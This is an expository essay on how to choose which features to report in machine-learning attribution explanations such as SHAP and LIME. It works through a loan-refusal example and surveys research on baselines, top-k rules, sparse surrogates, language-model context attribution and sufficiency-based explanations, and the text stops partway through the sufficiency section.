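# Selecting the relevant factors in feature-attribution explanations

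## What a feature attribution says, and why the list is long

A feature attribution explains one output of a machine-learning model by giving each input, or feature, a share of that output. This share is the feature's attribution. A feature can be a person's income, a word in an e-mail, a patch of pixels in a photograph or a component inside the model, as long as the explanation treats it as one unit. People use these explanations because many accurate models, such as neural networks and large collections of decision trees, carry out too many operations for anyone to follow step by step. Chen, Covert and colleagues (2022), in *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions*, counted 24 algorithms for the most popular family of methods alone. They trace part of the demand for explanations to law, including the American rule that lenders must give reasons when they turn someone down.

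An explanation often lists dozens of attributions for a single output, most of them small, and someone who wants to know why an application failed cannot do much with so many numbers. Researchers have therefore proposed relevance criteria, which are rules for choosing which features to keep in the explanation. One rule keeps the features with the largest attributions. Others keep a set of features that guarantees the outcome, features whose change would have altered it, features whose effect stands out from statistical noise, or features that matter to the person asking or the law that requires the explanation. These rules can pick different features for the same model and input, and the differences are easiest to see in a small example.

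### A refused loan

A lender scores applications by adding up penalty points. Ten features carry points, and one applicant has all ten.

| Feature | Penalty points |
|---|---|
| Missed payments | 20 |
| High card balances | 15 |
| Short employment | 10 |
| Short credit history | 10 |
| Recent applications | 5 |
| Recent move | 5 |
| No savings account | 5 |
| Newly opened account | 5 |
| Loan purpose | 2 |
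| Application channel | 2 |

The lender refuses every application with 50 points or more, so it refuses this applicant, who scores 79. The example is invented and far simpler than the models that attribution methods are meant to explain, but a reader can check each method's output by hand.

### Baseline plus contributions

Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, gave the definition of an additive attribution that later work, such as the software paper *midr* (2025), still uses. An attribution is additive when the shares, together with a starting value, add up to the output:

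$$f(x) = \phi_0 + \phi_1 + \phi_2 + \dots + \phi_M$$

Here $f(x)$ is the model's output for the input $x$, $M$ is the number of features, and $\phi_i$ is the attribution to feature $i$. The starting value $\phi_0$ is the output for the baseline, the reference input or population against which the method measures contributions. For the loan, a natural baseline is an imaginary applicant with none of the ten features, who scores 0. The equation becomes 79 = 0 + 20 + 15 + 10 + 10 + 5 + 5 + 5 + 5 + 2 + 2.

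The survey *Explainable Artificial Intelligence Approaches* (2021) gives a similar example from a real credit-default model. The model gave one borrower a default prediction of 1.00, compared with an average of 0.53 over the dataset. The attributions divide this difference of 0.47 among the features. The current unpaid balance accounts for 0.36, and all the other features together account for the remaining 0.11.

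The shares are harder to read off a complicated model than off a points table, so a method has to estimate them. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin introduced one such method, LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations), in *Why Should I Trust You?* (2016). LIME fits a simple model to the complicated one in the neighbourhood of a single input. It first makes many variants of the input by switching features off at random (deleting words from a text, or greying out patches of an image). It runs the complicated model on every variant, then fits a linear model to the outputs, in which variants closer to the original count for more. The coefficients of that linear model are the attributions. Ribeiro and colleagues applied LIME to a classifier that separated posts about atheism from posts about Christianity with 94% accuracy on texts outside its training data. For one post, the words with the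 most weight included "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have nothing to do with either subject, and nobody could have seen this from the accuracy figure alone.

LIME keeps its lists short by having the user set a number $K$, the maximum number of features the linear model may contain. Ribeiro and colleagues impose this cap because no user can be expected to understand a prediction to which hundreds or thousands of features contribute, even if every weight is shown. They suggest that $K$ could be as large as the user can handle. This is a sensible engineering decision, and it already makes what counts as part of the explanation depend on how much the reader can take in.

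### The Shapley value

SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations), the method that Lundberg and Lee proposed, takes its shares from game theory. Lloyd Shapley's problem in 1953 was how to divide the proceeds of a joint effort fairly among the people who took part. Chen and colleagues illustrate it with a company whose profit depends on which employees come to work. To find what one employee deserves, compare the profit with and without her, for every group of colleagues she might join, and take a weighted average of the differences. In a model the features are the employees and the output is the profit:

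$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr]$$

$N$ is the set of all $n$ features, and $S$ runs over every group that leaves out feature $i$. The term $v(S)$ is the model's output when only the features in $S$ are present, so the square bracket is the difference that feature $i$ makes when it joins that group. If the features are added one at a time in a random order, the fraction in front is the probability that exactly the members of $S$ come before $i$. A feature's Shapley value is therefore its average marginal contribution over all orders in which features can join the baseline.

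For the loan score, the order makes no difference because missed payments add 20 points regardless of the other features. The order matters when features interact. Suppose another lender's score adds 10 points only if an applicant has both short employment and no savings account. The first of these features to enter adds nothing, and the second adds all 10 points. Each feature enters second in half the orders, so each gets 5 points on average.

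The Shapley value is appealing because it is the only additive attribution with three properties, as Lundberg and Lee show by adapting older results from game theory. The shares add up to the output; a feature that is missing from the input gets nothing; and if a model changes so that a feature contributes at least as much as before in every combination, its attribution does not fall. LIME's usual settings violate the first property, the third, or both. Computing the Shapley value exactly requires considering every group of features. Ten features form 1,024 groups, and each extra feature doubles the number, so practical versions sample the groups or exploit the structure of particular models such as decision trees.

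However, the proof establishes uniqueness only for a given function $v$, and defining $v$ requires deciding what "absent" means. In *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, Sundararajan and Najmi (2019) list published methods that all cite the theorem but define $v$ differently and return very different numbers. They think this makes the uniqueness result meaningless. This is harsh, since the mathematics is sound, but it is a fair criticism of how people cite the theorem.

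### What the baseline does

A model usually cannot run with a feature such as income left blank, so the attribution method fills the gap with a value from the baseline.

The simplest baseline is a row of zeros, which *A Baseline for Shapley Values in MLPs* (2020) describes as standard practice and criticises. Zeros can mislead because the meaning of zero often depends on an arbitrary choice of coding. Chen and colleagues take a linear model that uses height, weight and gender, and explain its output for a man. His gender gets an attribution of zero if the data code men as 0 and −10 if they code men as 1, although the model and the man are the same. An average baseline removes this problem but creates another, because the average person in such data is half male and half female.

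Many methods therefore compare the input with a whole population and average the results. For a linear model with independent features, the attribution is the feature's weight times the difference between the input's value and the population average. If 30% of past applicants had missed payments, this feature contributes 20 × (1 − 0.3) = 14 points to the refused applicant's score instead of 20. Features that an applicant lacks can also receive nonzero attributions. If 40% of past applicants had moved recently, an applicant who has not moved gets 5 × (0 − 0.4) = −2 points for that feature.

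Both 14 and 20 are correct, but 14 is measured from a typical applicant and 20 from one with no penalties. *The Explanation Game* (2019) argues that whoever wants the explanation should choose the reference population deliberately, instead of leaving it as a hidden setting in the software. In a medical example from Chen and colleagues, the baseline is older men, so the attributions explain why one older man's risk of death differs from that of other older men, and his age and sex contribute little. For the loan, the all-zero baseline has a clear meaning (no penalties), and the attributions to the score under it are the points in the table.

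### Where the length comes from

Additivity is the main cause of long lists. Sundararajan and Najmi call this requirement efficiency, meaning that the attributions must add up to the entire difference between the output and the baseline. Without loan purpose and application channel, the rest of the applicant's list adds up to 75, which is not her score. Every feature that moves the output, even slightly, will normally get an entry, and a modern model may use hundreds. A population baseline lengthens the list further, because each feature on which the applicant differs from the average then gets a share, including features she does not have.

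Correlated features can add entries for inputs that the model does not use, depending on how the method fills in absent features. A marginal method draws their values from the whole population, regardless of the values that are present. A conditional method draws them only from cases that resemble the input in the features present. Suppose the lender's form also has a box for a new telephone number, which carries no points, and that half of all applicants have moved recently and exactly these people tick the box. For an applicant who has moved, the 5-point penalty is 2.5 points above the average. The marginal method attributes all 2.5 points to the move. Under the conditional method, a ticked box is equally good evidence of the penalty, so the move and the telephone number get 1.25 points each.

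Sundararajan and Najmi found the same thing in real data. They trained a linear model on data from 442 diabetes patients to predict how the disease would progress. The fitted model used three of the ten features: body mass index, blood pressure and one blood measurement. The conditional method still gave non-zero attributions to the seven unused features, while a method with a fixed baseline gave them zero. They also describe an extreme case in which no other patient shares any of a patient's exact values, so conditioning on any one feature singles that patient out. The first feature in each order is then assigned the whole difference, and after averaging over the orders, all ten features receive equal attributions.

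For some purposes this is a bug. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) describes the difference more neutrally, calling marginal attributions "true to the model" and conditional ones "true to the data". An engineer debugging the lender's system should care that the telephone box carries no points. Somebody who suspects that a model relies on race through a correlated feature, such as a postcode, may want the conditional version. It can reveal such dependence, as Chen and colleagues note, and it does so by making the list longer.

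*Feature Attribution in 5G Intrusion Detection* (Uccello and Nadjm-Tehrani, 2025) gives an example of how long the lists get in practice. Uccello and Nadjm-Tehrani trained a classifier built from decision trees to raise alerts about attacks on mobile networks, then applied SHAP to 268 correct alerts from three datasets.

| Dataset | Features available | Features with a positive attribution, per alert |
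|---|---|---|
| 5G-NIDD (floods and port scans) | 92 | 20–25 |
| MSA (attacks on signalling between phones and network) | 478 | 59–90 |
| PFCP (attacks on sessions in the network core) | 83 | 16–20 |

These counts leave out negative attributions, which belong to features that weighed against an alert, so the full list of non-zero shares can be longer. They include features with tiny attributions, which Uccello and Nadjm-Tehrani kept because dropping them would have meant choosing "an arbitrary threshold". A stricter rule would shrink the counts, perhaps by a lot, but someone would have to justify it. Most features in each dataset received no positive share, but an operator responding to an attack on signalling would still face at least 59 entries for a single alert.

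### The score and the refusal

Philosophers use the word explanandum for whatever an explanation has to account for. The loan example has two explananda, the score of 79 and the refusal, and they are easy to confuse. The refusal would have been the same at 50 points or at 70.

A loan applicant usually cares about the refusal. Watson, Gultchin and colleagues (2021), in *Local Explanations via Necessity and Sufficiency*, give the example of a borrower who is probably less curious about her exact credit score than about why it falls on the wrong side of the lender's threshold. She wants to know why she was refused rather than approved. Philosophers call the alternative, approval, the foil. Fernández-Loría, Provost and Han (2020), in *Explaining Data-Driven Decisions made by AI Systems*, add a practical reason to distinguish explaining the decision from explaining the model's prediction, which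 is that a lender's decision often depends on more than the prediction. If the interest rate is high enough, a lender may approve someone with a fairly high risk of default, so explaining the predicted risk does not by itself explain the decision.

Attribution methods can take either explanandum as their target, and the numbers change with it. Code refusal as 1 and approval as 0, keep the all-zero baseline, and apply the Shapley formula to the decision. A feature now earns credit only in those orders in which its arrival carries the total across 50. Missed payments get about 0.30 of the refusal, against a quarter of the score. High card balances get 0.20, short employment and short credit history 0.13 each, and each of the 5-point features 0.06. Loan purpose and application channel get exactly zero. All the other penalties come in multiples of five, so the 4 points that these two can add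 between them never lift a total from 45 to 50. (Had the lender set the threshold at 52, both would have counted.)

Kumar and Chandran (2021), in *Is Shapley Explanation for a model unique?*, found sharper disagreements in a standard statistical model of the kind banks use for credit decisions. The same model can output log-odds (a weighted sum of the features), a probability, or a decision to accept or reject. The choice of output can change which feature matters most, and even whether a feature counts for or against the applicant. In one case, the model has two features, an applicant is exactly average on both, and the average applicant would be approved. Neither feature gets any share of the log-odds, since neither moves the weighted sum away from its average. Both get a positive share of the approval, because fixing a feature at its average removes the chance that it was bad enough to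 cause a rejection. Kumar and Chandran conclude that a model has no unique Shapley explanation until someone specifies which output to explain.

Changing the explanandum shortens the loan list only from ten entries to eight. Cutting further by eye is risky. A letter that mentioned only missed payments and high card balances would name the two largest items, but they account for 35 points, and the lender approves applications with 35 points. A letter that listed all eight would be accurate but would leave the applicant about as unsure as before of why the lender turned her down. Each relevance criterion gives an answer to which of the ten features belong in the explanation, and philosophers of explanation have long disagreed about whether such an answer may rest on pragmatic choices. A choice is pragmatic when someone's interests, knowledge or purposes settle it, rather than the model and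 the input. Stopping at four reasons because the applicant will not read a fifth is a pragmatic choice, whereas the 2 points for loan purpose are a fact about the lender's model.

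## Relevance as the size of the contribution

The most widely used relevance criterion keeps the features with the largest attributions and drops the rest. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists who use attribution methods at American technology and finance companies. Twenty-one of them said the set of top features was the most critical information they rely on, and they typically looked at the top five to ten.

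### Where to cut

A top-k rule keeps a fixed number of features. A minimum-share rule keeps every feature whose attribution reaches some percentage of the total, however many there are. A cumulative rule works down the ranking, adding up attributions, and stops when the running total reaches a given percentage. For the refused applicant's score of 79, the rules give these lists:

| Rule | Features kept | Points covered |
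|---|---|---|
| Top 3 | Missed payments, high card balances, and one of the two 10-point features | 45 |
| Share of at least 10% (7.9 points) | Missed payments, high card balances, short employment, short credit history | 55 |
| Cumulative share of 80% (63.2 points) | The same four, and two of the four 5-point features | 65 |

The top-3 rule has room for only one of short employment and short credit history, which contribute equally. The cumulative rule requires two of four equal features, which leaves six possible pairs. Software will break such ties by something like column order. A population baseline would break the first tie, but for a reason that has little to do with this applicant. If 30% of past applicants had short employment and 40% had a short credit history, the two features would contribute 7 and 6 points, and short employment would make the list because fewer people share it.

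The minimum-share rule does best here. No features tie at its cutoff, and because no feature contributes between 5 and 10 points, any percentage from 6.4% to 12.6% keeps the same four features. A size rule can place its cutoff in a gap like this, but when attributions decline smoothly, the list depends on the percentage someone chooses. The cumulative rule also behaves oddly in that the features it drops add up to 14 points, more than either of the 10-point features it keeps.

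Percentages of the total also stop making sense when attributions differ in sign. If three features contribute +30, +10 and −35 points, the total is 5 and the first feature's share is 600%. The usual remedy, as Krishna and colleagues note, is to rank features by absolute size, but for the loan this could list a feature that helped the applicant as a reason for refusing her. The selection also depends on what is being explained. The 80% rule keeps six features when applied to the score but five when applied to the refusal, because missed payments and high card balances have larger shares of the refusal.

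People often explain a model as a whole by listing the features with the largest coefficients. Moeyersoms, d'Alessandro and colleagues (2016) show in *Explaining Classification Models Built on High-Dimensional Sparse Data* that this can work badly. Their model predicted who would be interested in a luxury retailer from several million features, one for each web address a person might have visited. An address can have a large coefficient and still explain almost nobody's classification, because almost nobody visits it. Moeyersoms and colleagues therefore computed Shapley values for each person's classification and summed them over everyone. They then counted how many people the model would still classify as interested if only the top k addresses counted. For almost any k, the ranking by coefficient accounted for about half as many people as the ranking by summed Shapley values. eBay ranked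 third by summed Shapley values and 17th by coefficient.

### Estimating the top k

Software usually estimates Shapley values from samples, so a top-k list can contain the wrong features. Kariyappa, Lécué and colleagues (2023), in *SHAP@k*, looked for a way to get the list right without computing every attribution precisely. They work at the bank J.P. Morgan, and their motivating case is a lender that has to tell a rejected applicant the top factors against her. Their method returns k features with this guarantee:

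$$\Pr\bigl[\phi_i \ge \phi_{(k)} - \varepsilon \ \text{ for every returned feature } i\,\bigr] \ \ge\ 1-\delta$$

Here $\phi_{(k)}$ is the k-th largest true Shapley value, $\varepsilon$ is a tolerance and $\delta$ is the probability of failure. Except in the rare runs that fail, a feature from outside the true top k can be listed only if its true Shapley value is within $\varepsilon$ of $\phi_{(k)}$.

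The obvious way to achieve this is to keep sampling until every feature has a confidence interval (a range that very probably contains the true value) no wider than $\varepsilon$. That wastes effort, because a feature far ahead of the others belongs on the list whether its value is 0.40 or 0.45. SHAP@k instead borrows a procedure from research on multi-armed bandits, the problem of finding the best-paying slot machines in as few pulls as possible:

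1. Take a minimum number of samples for every feature, and divide the features into a provisional top k and the rest.
2. Find the member of the top k whose interval reaches lowest, and the outsider whose interval reaches highest.
3. Stop if the outsider's upper end exceeds the member's lower end by no more than $\varepsilon$. Otherwise take more samples for these two features only, update the groups, and return to step 2.

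Kariyappa and colleagues tested this on neural networks they had trained on four credit datasets. For each rejected applicant, they looked for the four factors that counted most against them, using an approved applicant as the baseline. They set the tolerance at 0.005 and the failure probability at one in a million. The average number of model runs fell from 397,607 to 27,982 on the German Credit data, and from 10,501 to 3,184 on a dataset with only 11 features.

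The method makes estimation more efficient, but it does not rank the k features or help decide whether k should be four or seven. It also has the same difficulties as SHAP with correlated features. If two features tie for the last of the k places, as the applicant's two 10-point features do, selecting either one satisfies the guarantee.

### Surrogates with few features

LIME shortens its list in advance, by capping the number of features in its linear model (a surrogate for the complicated one). A related approach is to charge the surrogate for every unit of weight it uses:

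$$\min_{b,\,w}\ \frac{1}{2n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Bigl(y_i - b - \sum_j w_j v_{ij}\Bigr)^2 + \lambda\sum_j |w_j|$$

The complicated model gives output $y_i$ for the $i$-th variant of the input, and $v_{ij}$ is 1 if feature $j$ is present in that variant and 0 if it is absent. The first term measures how badly the linear model fits. The second is the L1 penalty, which grows with the total size of the weights $w_j$, and $\lambda$ controls its strength. Statisticians call this procedure LASSO. If giving a feature some weight would improve the fit by less than it would increase the penalty, LASSO sets that weight to exactly zero, which removes the feature from the explanation.

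In the loan example, suppose a coin flip decides whether each of the ten features is present in each variant. With enough variants, LASSO subtracts $4\lambda$ points from every weight and sets to zero any weight that would otherwise turn negative. At $\lambda = 1.5$ it subtracts 6 points, leaving 14 for missed payments, 9 for card balances and 4 each for short employment and short credit history. These are the four features that the 10% rule kept. No value of $\lambda$ gives a list of exactly three, because both 10-point features drop out at the same value. The remaining weights add up to 31, and with its constant term of 24 the linear model would predict a score of 55 for an applicant who scores 79. A sparse surrogate is short because it gives up additivity, the property that makes ordinary attribution lists long. Refitting the four remaining weights without the penalty would restore them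 to 20, 15, 10 and 10, but their sum would still be 24 points short of the applicant's score.

### What counts as one feature

Every size rule depends on how someone has divided the input into features. If the lender records missed payments by quarter, that one 20-point feature becomes four features of 5 points each. The applicant's history and her score of 79 stay the same, but high card balances now rank first, and the top three are card balances, short employment and short credit history. The 10% rule keeps the same three and drops missed payments, although together they still lower her score more than anything else. The 80% rule now keeps nine features. Six of them come from a group of eight that contribute 5 points each, so there are 28 ways to choose those six.

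The four quarterly attributions for the score still add up to the original 20 points, so a careful reader could recombine them. The attributions for the refusal do not add up in this way. Missed payments get about 0.30 of the refusal as a single feature. When they are split into four features, they get about 0.06 each and 0.25 in total, and the share of high card balances rises from 0.20 to 0.22. Splitting one feature can therefore change the attributions of other features.

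Krishna and colleagues describe the German Credit data as having 20 features, while Kariyappa and colleagues list 61 for the same data, presumably because they gave each possible answer to a multiple-choice question its own column. A list of the top four of 61 columns can leave out a question whose influence is split across several columns.

The natural repair is to group features, and Kariyappa and colleagues mention a version of SHAP that assigns attributions to groups of highly correlated features. But it is as easy to group too much as to split too much. Combining short employment and short credit history into "short track record" creates a feature with 20 points, which ties for first place. The lender's model adds the same points under every grouping, so it gives no basis for choosing between them. A size rule needs an independent reason for its units, such as that they are the items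 on the application form or the things an applicant could change separately.

### Shares when features interact

The loan score is a sum, so it is easy to say how many points each feature contributed. Many models are not sums. Take a model with two features that outputs 1 if both are present and 0 otherwise, which logicians write as $f = x_1 \text{ AND } x_2$. With both present and a baseline of neither, the features split the output equally, as with the joint 10-point penalty for short employment and no savings account. Each Shapley value is therefore 1/2, although removing either feature loses everything. Two other simple models give the same shares:

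| Model, with both features present | Shapley values | Loss when one feature is removed |
|---|---|---|
| Both are needed (AND) | 1/2 and 1/2 | 1 |
| Either is enough (OR) | 1/2 and 1/2 | 0 |
| Average of the two | 1/2 and 1/2 | 1/2 |

"Half" describes what a feature does only in the last model, but a rule that keeps features with large shares treats all three models alike.

Long before machine learning, biologists and philosophers had this same argument about how much of an organism's traits to credit to its genes and how much to its environment. The geneticist Richard Lewontin, in *The Analysis of Variance and the Analysis of Causes* (1974), argued that when causes interact, dividing an individual outcome between them makes no sense. If two men build a wall by each laying bricks, we can count the bricks each man laid. If one mixes the mortar while the other lays the bricks, we cannot measure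 how much of the wall is due to each. Lewontin thought a person's height was like the second wall, and that it was absurd to credit so many inches to genes and so many to environment. He also objected to using the analysis of variance to make such divisions. This statistical method measures how much differences in genes and in environment account for differences within a particular population, and the result can change when the population does.

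In *Apportioning Causal Responsibility* (1988), the philosopher of biology Elliott Sober distinguished how much each cause contributed to an effect from which cause made more difference. When gravity and an electrical force both act on a particle, we can calculate how much each contributed, because each force has its own component and the components combine into the total force. Genes and environment have no common unit that would allow this. Sober also held that a cause's contribution to one event should depend on what happened in that event, not on what happened to other individuals.

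The loan score under the all-zero baseline meets these standards. The lender measures every factor in penalty points and adds them up, and the attributions don't depend on other applicants. A population baseline fails Sober's last test because if the proportion of past applicants with missed payments rose from 30% to 50%, this applicant's attribution for missed payments would fall from 14 points to 10, even though nothing about her had changed. The AND model fails Lewontin's test because its factors don't contribute additively.

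When two features play identical roles, an explanation can report that they produced the output together, which is shorter and more accurate than giving each of them half. A defender of the Shapley value can reply that it is not meant to uncover a division that was already there, but is the only division that satisfies certain reasonable conditions, and that an equal split is the only fair one in this case. I think this reply works for Shapley's original problem, where somebody has to be paid and the payments must add up to the total, but an explanation doesn't have to divide the output at all.

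### Passages and circuits in language models

Size rules matter most when there are hundreds of features. A language model that answers a question from a long document may be given hundreds of sentences, and a reader wants to know which of them led to the answer. In *ContextCite*, Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024) treat each sentence as a feature. They repeatedly delete about half of the sentences at random and record how probable the original answer remains. They then fit a sparse linear surrogate to the results by LASSO, with a penalty of 0.01, and use its weights as the attributions. In one example, 32 rounds of deletion were enough for a document of 98 sentences.

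A few rounds of deletion are enough only because few sentences matter. Cohen-Wang and colleagues checked this by deleting sentences one at a time and counting a sentence as relevant if its removal changed the probability of a generated statement by a factor of at least two. The number of relevant sentences was often small, even in long documents. The factor of two is itself a size threshold, and it is generous in some cases because a drop from 0.0002 to 0.0001 counts as much as a drop from 0.9 to 0.45. But there is also independent evidence that few sentences matter. With few rounds of deletion, the sparse model predicted the effect of new deletions better than a linear model without the penalty did, so the sparsity is partly a fact about how language models use documents.

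To compare attribution methods, Cohen-Wang and colleagues delete the k sentences that a method ranks highest and measure how far the log-probability of the answer $R$ falls:

$$\text{drop}_k = \log p(R \mid \text{full context}) - \log p(R \mid \text{context without the top } k)$$

With k set to 1, 3 and 5, ContextCite matched or beat the alternatives tested, including rankings by the model's attention weights and by similarity of meaning. Llama-3-8B, a small open model, answered questions better and judged the correctness of its own answers better when given only the top k sentences instead of the whole document. The shortened texts ranged from 2 to 16 sentences on one dataset and from 8 to 128 on another. When performance on a task can be measured, k can be chosen by comparing results at different values.

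Cohen-Wang and colleagues note that their method handles repeated information poorly. If several sentences contain the same information, the answer changes only when all of them are deleted, which a linear model cannot represent. Suppose the output is 1 if at least one of six sentences stating the same fact remains, and 0 otherwise. Under random deletion each sentence gets a weight of only 1/32, and a penalty of 0.01 sets all six weights to zero. The explanation would then omit the one fact on which the answer depends. Deleting one sentence at a time also fails, because removing a single copy doesn't change the output. *AttriBoT* (2024) reduces the compute needed for one-at-a-time attribution, partly by using smaller models as stand-ins, and reports that smaller stand-ins give less faithful attributions. *Learning to Attribute with Attention* (2025) applies ContextCite's fit to single tokens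 (words or pieces of words) with the same penalty of 0.01.

Researchers who study the internals of language models face even longer lists of factors. *Circuit Tracing*, published in Transformer Circuits Thread by researchers at the AI company Anthropic, replaces parts of a model with a more interpretable component trained to imitate them. The researchers then trace the steps of the computation for a given prompt and draw them as an attribution graph, whose nodes feed into one another and finally into the output. Users can apply a cumulative rule to make the graph readable. For example, the LessWrong post *automated circuit interpretation via probe prompting* uses Anthropic's open-source library and selects nodes by a cumulative influence threshold.

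A cumulative rule limits how much influence the pruned graph leaves out, but it doesn't guarantee a small graph. If ten nodes have 5% of the influence each and a thousand others have 0.05% each, an 80% threshold keeps the ten large nodes and 600 of the small ones, even though the 400 it drops are each just as influential as those 600. A top-10 rule gives a readable graph but leaves out half the influence. Under either rule, the shares describe the imitation, so they explain the original model only as far as the imitation is accurate.

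In *Tracing Computation Density in LLMs*, Kervadec, Lysova and colleagues (2026) look for the subgraph of a chosen size that best approximates the model's full output. Unlike selecting the nodes with the largest individual shares, this method evaluates nodes as a set, so it can include two nodes that matter only together. They found that a small subgraph, mostly from the model's early layers, could reconstruct the head of the output distribution (the most probable next tokens). A subgraph large enough to explain the model's top prediction may therefore be too small to explain how it ranked less likely tokens.

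The choice of unit matters here too, because a component can make a large contribution without each of its parts doing so. *Multi-Granular Node Pruning for Circuit Discovery* (2025) prunes models down to the level of individual neurons and finds that many neurons are irrelevant even though they belong to components that coarser methods had identified as important.

### Do methods agree on the top features?

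If the top features were simply there to be found, different attribution methods should find roughly the same ones. Krishna and colleagues tested this with a measure they call feature agreement, the fraction of the top k that two explanations have in common:

$$\text{FeatureAgreement}(E_a, E_b, k) = \frac{|\text{top}_k(E_a) \cap \text{top}_k(E_b)|}{k}$$

Stricter versions also require a feature to have the same rank, the same sign, or both. The comparison covered LIME, a sampling version of SHAP and four gradient-based methods. A gradient is the slope of the output as one feature changes slightly. One of the four, Integrated Gradients, averages the slope along a straight line from the baseline to the input and multiplies it by the feature's change between the two.

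On COMPAS, a seven-feature dataset about criminal defendants, the methods agreed more on which features were in the top five than on their order. This is weak evidence of agreement, because any two sets of five from seven features share at least three. Feature agreement therefore cannot fall below 0.6, and random lists would average 0.71. A dataset of news sentences gives a harder test. There k was 11, a quarter of the average sentence length, so random lists would agree on about a quarter of the words. The plain gradient and a variant that multiplies it by the input had a feature agreement of 0.61. But agreement was below 0.1 for most pairs of methods when a word also had to have the same rank in both lists.

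Agreement between methods was both highest and lowest on images. LIME and SHAP shared 95% of their top features when the features were large patches of the image. Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of the input, had a rank correlation of only 0.001 across individual pixels. Krishna and colleagues suggest that the size of the features may explain the difference. This is plausible given the effect of splitting in the loan example, but their comparison cannot establish it because the methods differed as well as the feature sizes.

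Some of this disagreement is harmless. A gradient describes a small change near the input and a Shapley value describes the difference from a baseline, so the two can rank features differently and both be correct. But people read both rankings as answers to the same question. Krishna and colleagues showed 25 researchers and practitioners pairs of conflicting explanations and asked which they would rely on. Participants' reasons included the method's theory, how recent it was, a match with their own intuition, and a belief that LIME and SHAP suit tabular data. Of the responses about daily work, 86% described either an arbitrary rule of thumb or no way of resolving disagreements. These responses came from only the 14 people who said they had met the problem in practice.

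In 2022, Tessa Han and Himabindu Lakkaraju, who had both worked on the disagreement study, looked for the reasons behind such conflicts in a follow-up with Suraj Srinivas. According to *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* by Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), the follow-up shows that for any attribution method in a broad class that includes SHAP, there is some neighbourhood of inputs where the attributions do not match the model. Bilodeau and colleagues prove a stronger result about the neighbourhood of the very input that the user wants to explain.

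### What a large attribution implies

Bilodeau and colleagues prove that, for any attribution method that is both complete (additive) and linear, it is unsafe to infer that the output depends heavily on a feature because its attribution is large, or that it does not because the attribution is zero. A method is linear if, when a model is a sum of separate functions of single features, each feature gets the attribution it would get from its own function alone. SHAP and Integrated Gradients have both properties. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of cancer trials that made this kind of inference, taking Shapley values near zero to mean that an eligibility rule had no effect on the measured survival benefit.

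The theorem concerns someone who sees only the attributions and wants to decide between two hypotheses about how the output behaves as one feature changes near the input, for instance whether it rises or falls with income. Call the probability of correctly accepting the first hypothesis the test's specificity, and the probability of correctly accepting the second its sensitivity, each taken for the least favourable model. Then for any way of drawing the conclusion from the attributions:

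$$\text{specificity} \le 1 - \text{sensitivity}$$

A coin flip already reaches this limit, with a specificity and a sensitivity of one half, so no rule based on the attributions can guarantee anything better.

The theorem needs two conditions. First, the baseline must include cases outside the neighbourhood that the user is asking about, which is nearly always true. Second, the possible models must be flexible enough to combine any behaviour near the input with a range of simple behaviours further away. Neural networks of reasonable size meet the second condition but linear models do not, so the theorem does not apply to the lender's points table. A large attribution in that table does mean that the score depends on the feature. The refusal may not depend on it, however, since the applicant would still score 59 and be refused without her missed payments.

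An example with one feature shows why the result holds. Two models predict the chance of approval from income. Both give 0.2 at the baseline income of $20,000 and 0.6 at the applicant's income of $40,000, so completeness requires an attribution of 0.4 to income in both. In the first model the chance rises steadily, while in the second it peaks at 0.7 at $35,000 and then falls. Earning slightly more would therefore help the applicant under the first model and hurt her under the second, even though the attribution is the same. A third model could give 0.6 at both incomes and change steeply around $40,000. Income would then get an attribution of zero even though the output is highly sensitive to it at that point.

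This is a worst-case result, and attributions might be more reliable on real models than on the ones in the proof. But Bilodeau and colleagues also prove that, for a very simple family of curves with randomly chosen coefficients, the sign of the attribution gives the wrong direction at least a quarter of the time. They also trained networks on five tabular and three image datasets, then changed single features by up to 10% of their range to see how the output changed. SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to random guessing in almost all the tests, both at predicting the direction of the change and at detecting whether the output was sensitive to a feature. Plain gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME did much better on some of the tabular data, but on images no method did much better than chance.

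The attributions still correctly divide the difference from the baseline. In the income example, 0.4 is exactly how much the approval chance differs between the two incomes. But a size rule selects features by their share of that difference, so a user who wants to know what would happen if a feature changed has to test the model directly. Bilodeau and colleagues show that if the output cannot change too abruptly, running the model on enough slightly altered inputs makes the chance of missing a real dependence as small as the user likes. By their formula, if a model's output changes no faster than its input, five runs are enough to detect a 1% change in output from a 5% change in one feature more than 90% of the time. For ten features that change together, the number rises to about 20,000.

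## Relevance as sufficiency

Another way to shorten the list is to find features that together guarantee the decision. Missed payments, high card balances, short employment and short credit history add up to 55 points, so the lender refuses anyone who has all four, whatever else is in the application. The three features chosen by the top-3 rule don't guarantee refusal. They add up to 45 points, and the lender would approve an applicant who had only those.

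### Minimal sufficient sets

Researchers who explain models with logic call such a set an abductive explanation, after abduction, the kind of reasoning that goes from an outcome back to something that would account for it. Marques-Silva (2022), in *Logic-Based Explainability in Machine Learning*, gives a definition with two parts. First, the set of features $X$ must be sufficient:

$$\forall x:\ \Bigl[\,x_i = v_i \ \text{ for every } i \in X\,\Bigr] \ \rightarrow\ \kappa(x) = c$$

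Here $\kappa$ is the classifier, $v$ is the input to explain, $c$ is the decision it received, and $x$ ranges over every possible input. The formula requires every input that agrees with $v$ on the features in $X$ to receive the same decision. The set must also be minimal, meaning that removing any feature makes it insufficient. Logicians call the resulting rule ("if an applicant has these four features, refuse") a prime implicant of the decision.

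Without the second part, the full list of ten features would qualify. Minimality also helps with models that people consider readable. Marques-Silva gives the example of a decision tree that classifies tic-tac-toe boards. For one board, the tree tests five squares, so an explanation read off the path would list all five. But every board with an X in both right-hand corners gets the same classification, so the other three squares are redundant.

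The refused applicant has 25 minimal sufficient sets:

| Penalties in the set | Features per set | Number of sets |
|---|---|---|
| 20, 15, 10, 10 | 4 | 1 |
| 20, 15, one 10, one 5 | 4 | 8 |
| 20, 15, three 5s | 5 | 4 |
| 20, both 10s, two 5s | 5 | 6 |
| 20, one 10, all four 5s | 6 | 2 |
| 15, both 10s, three 5s | 6 | 4 |

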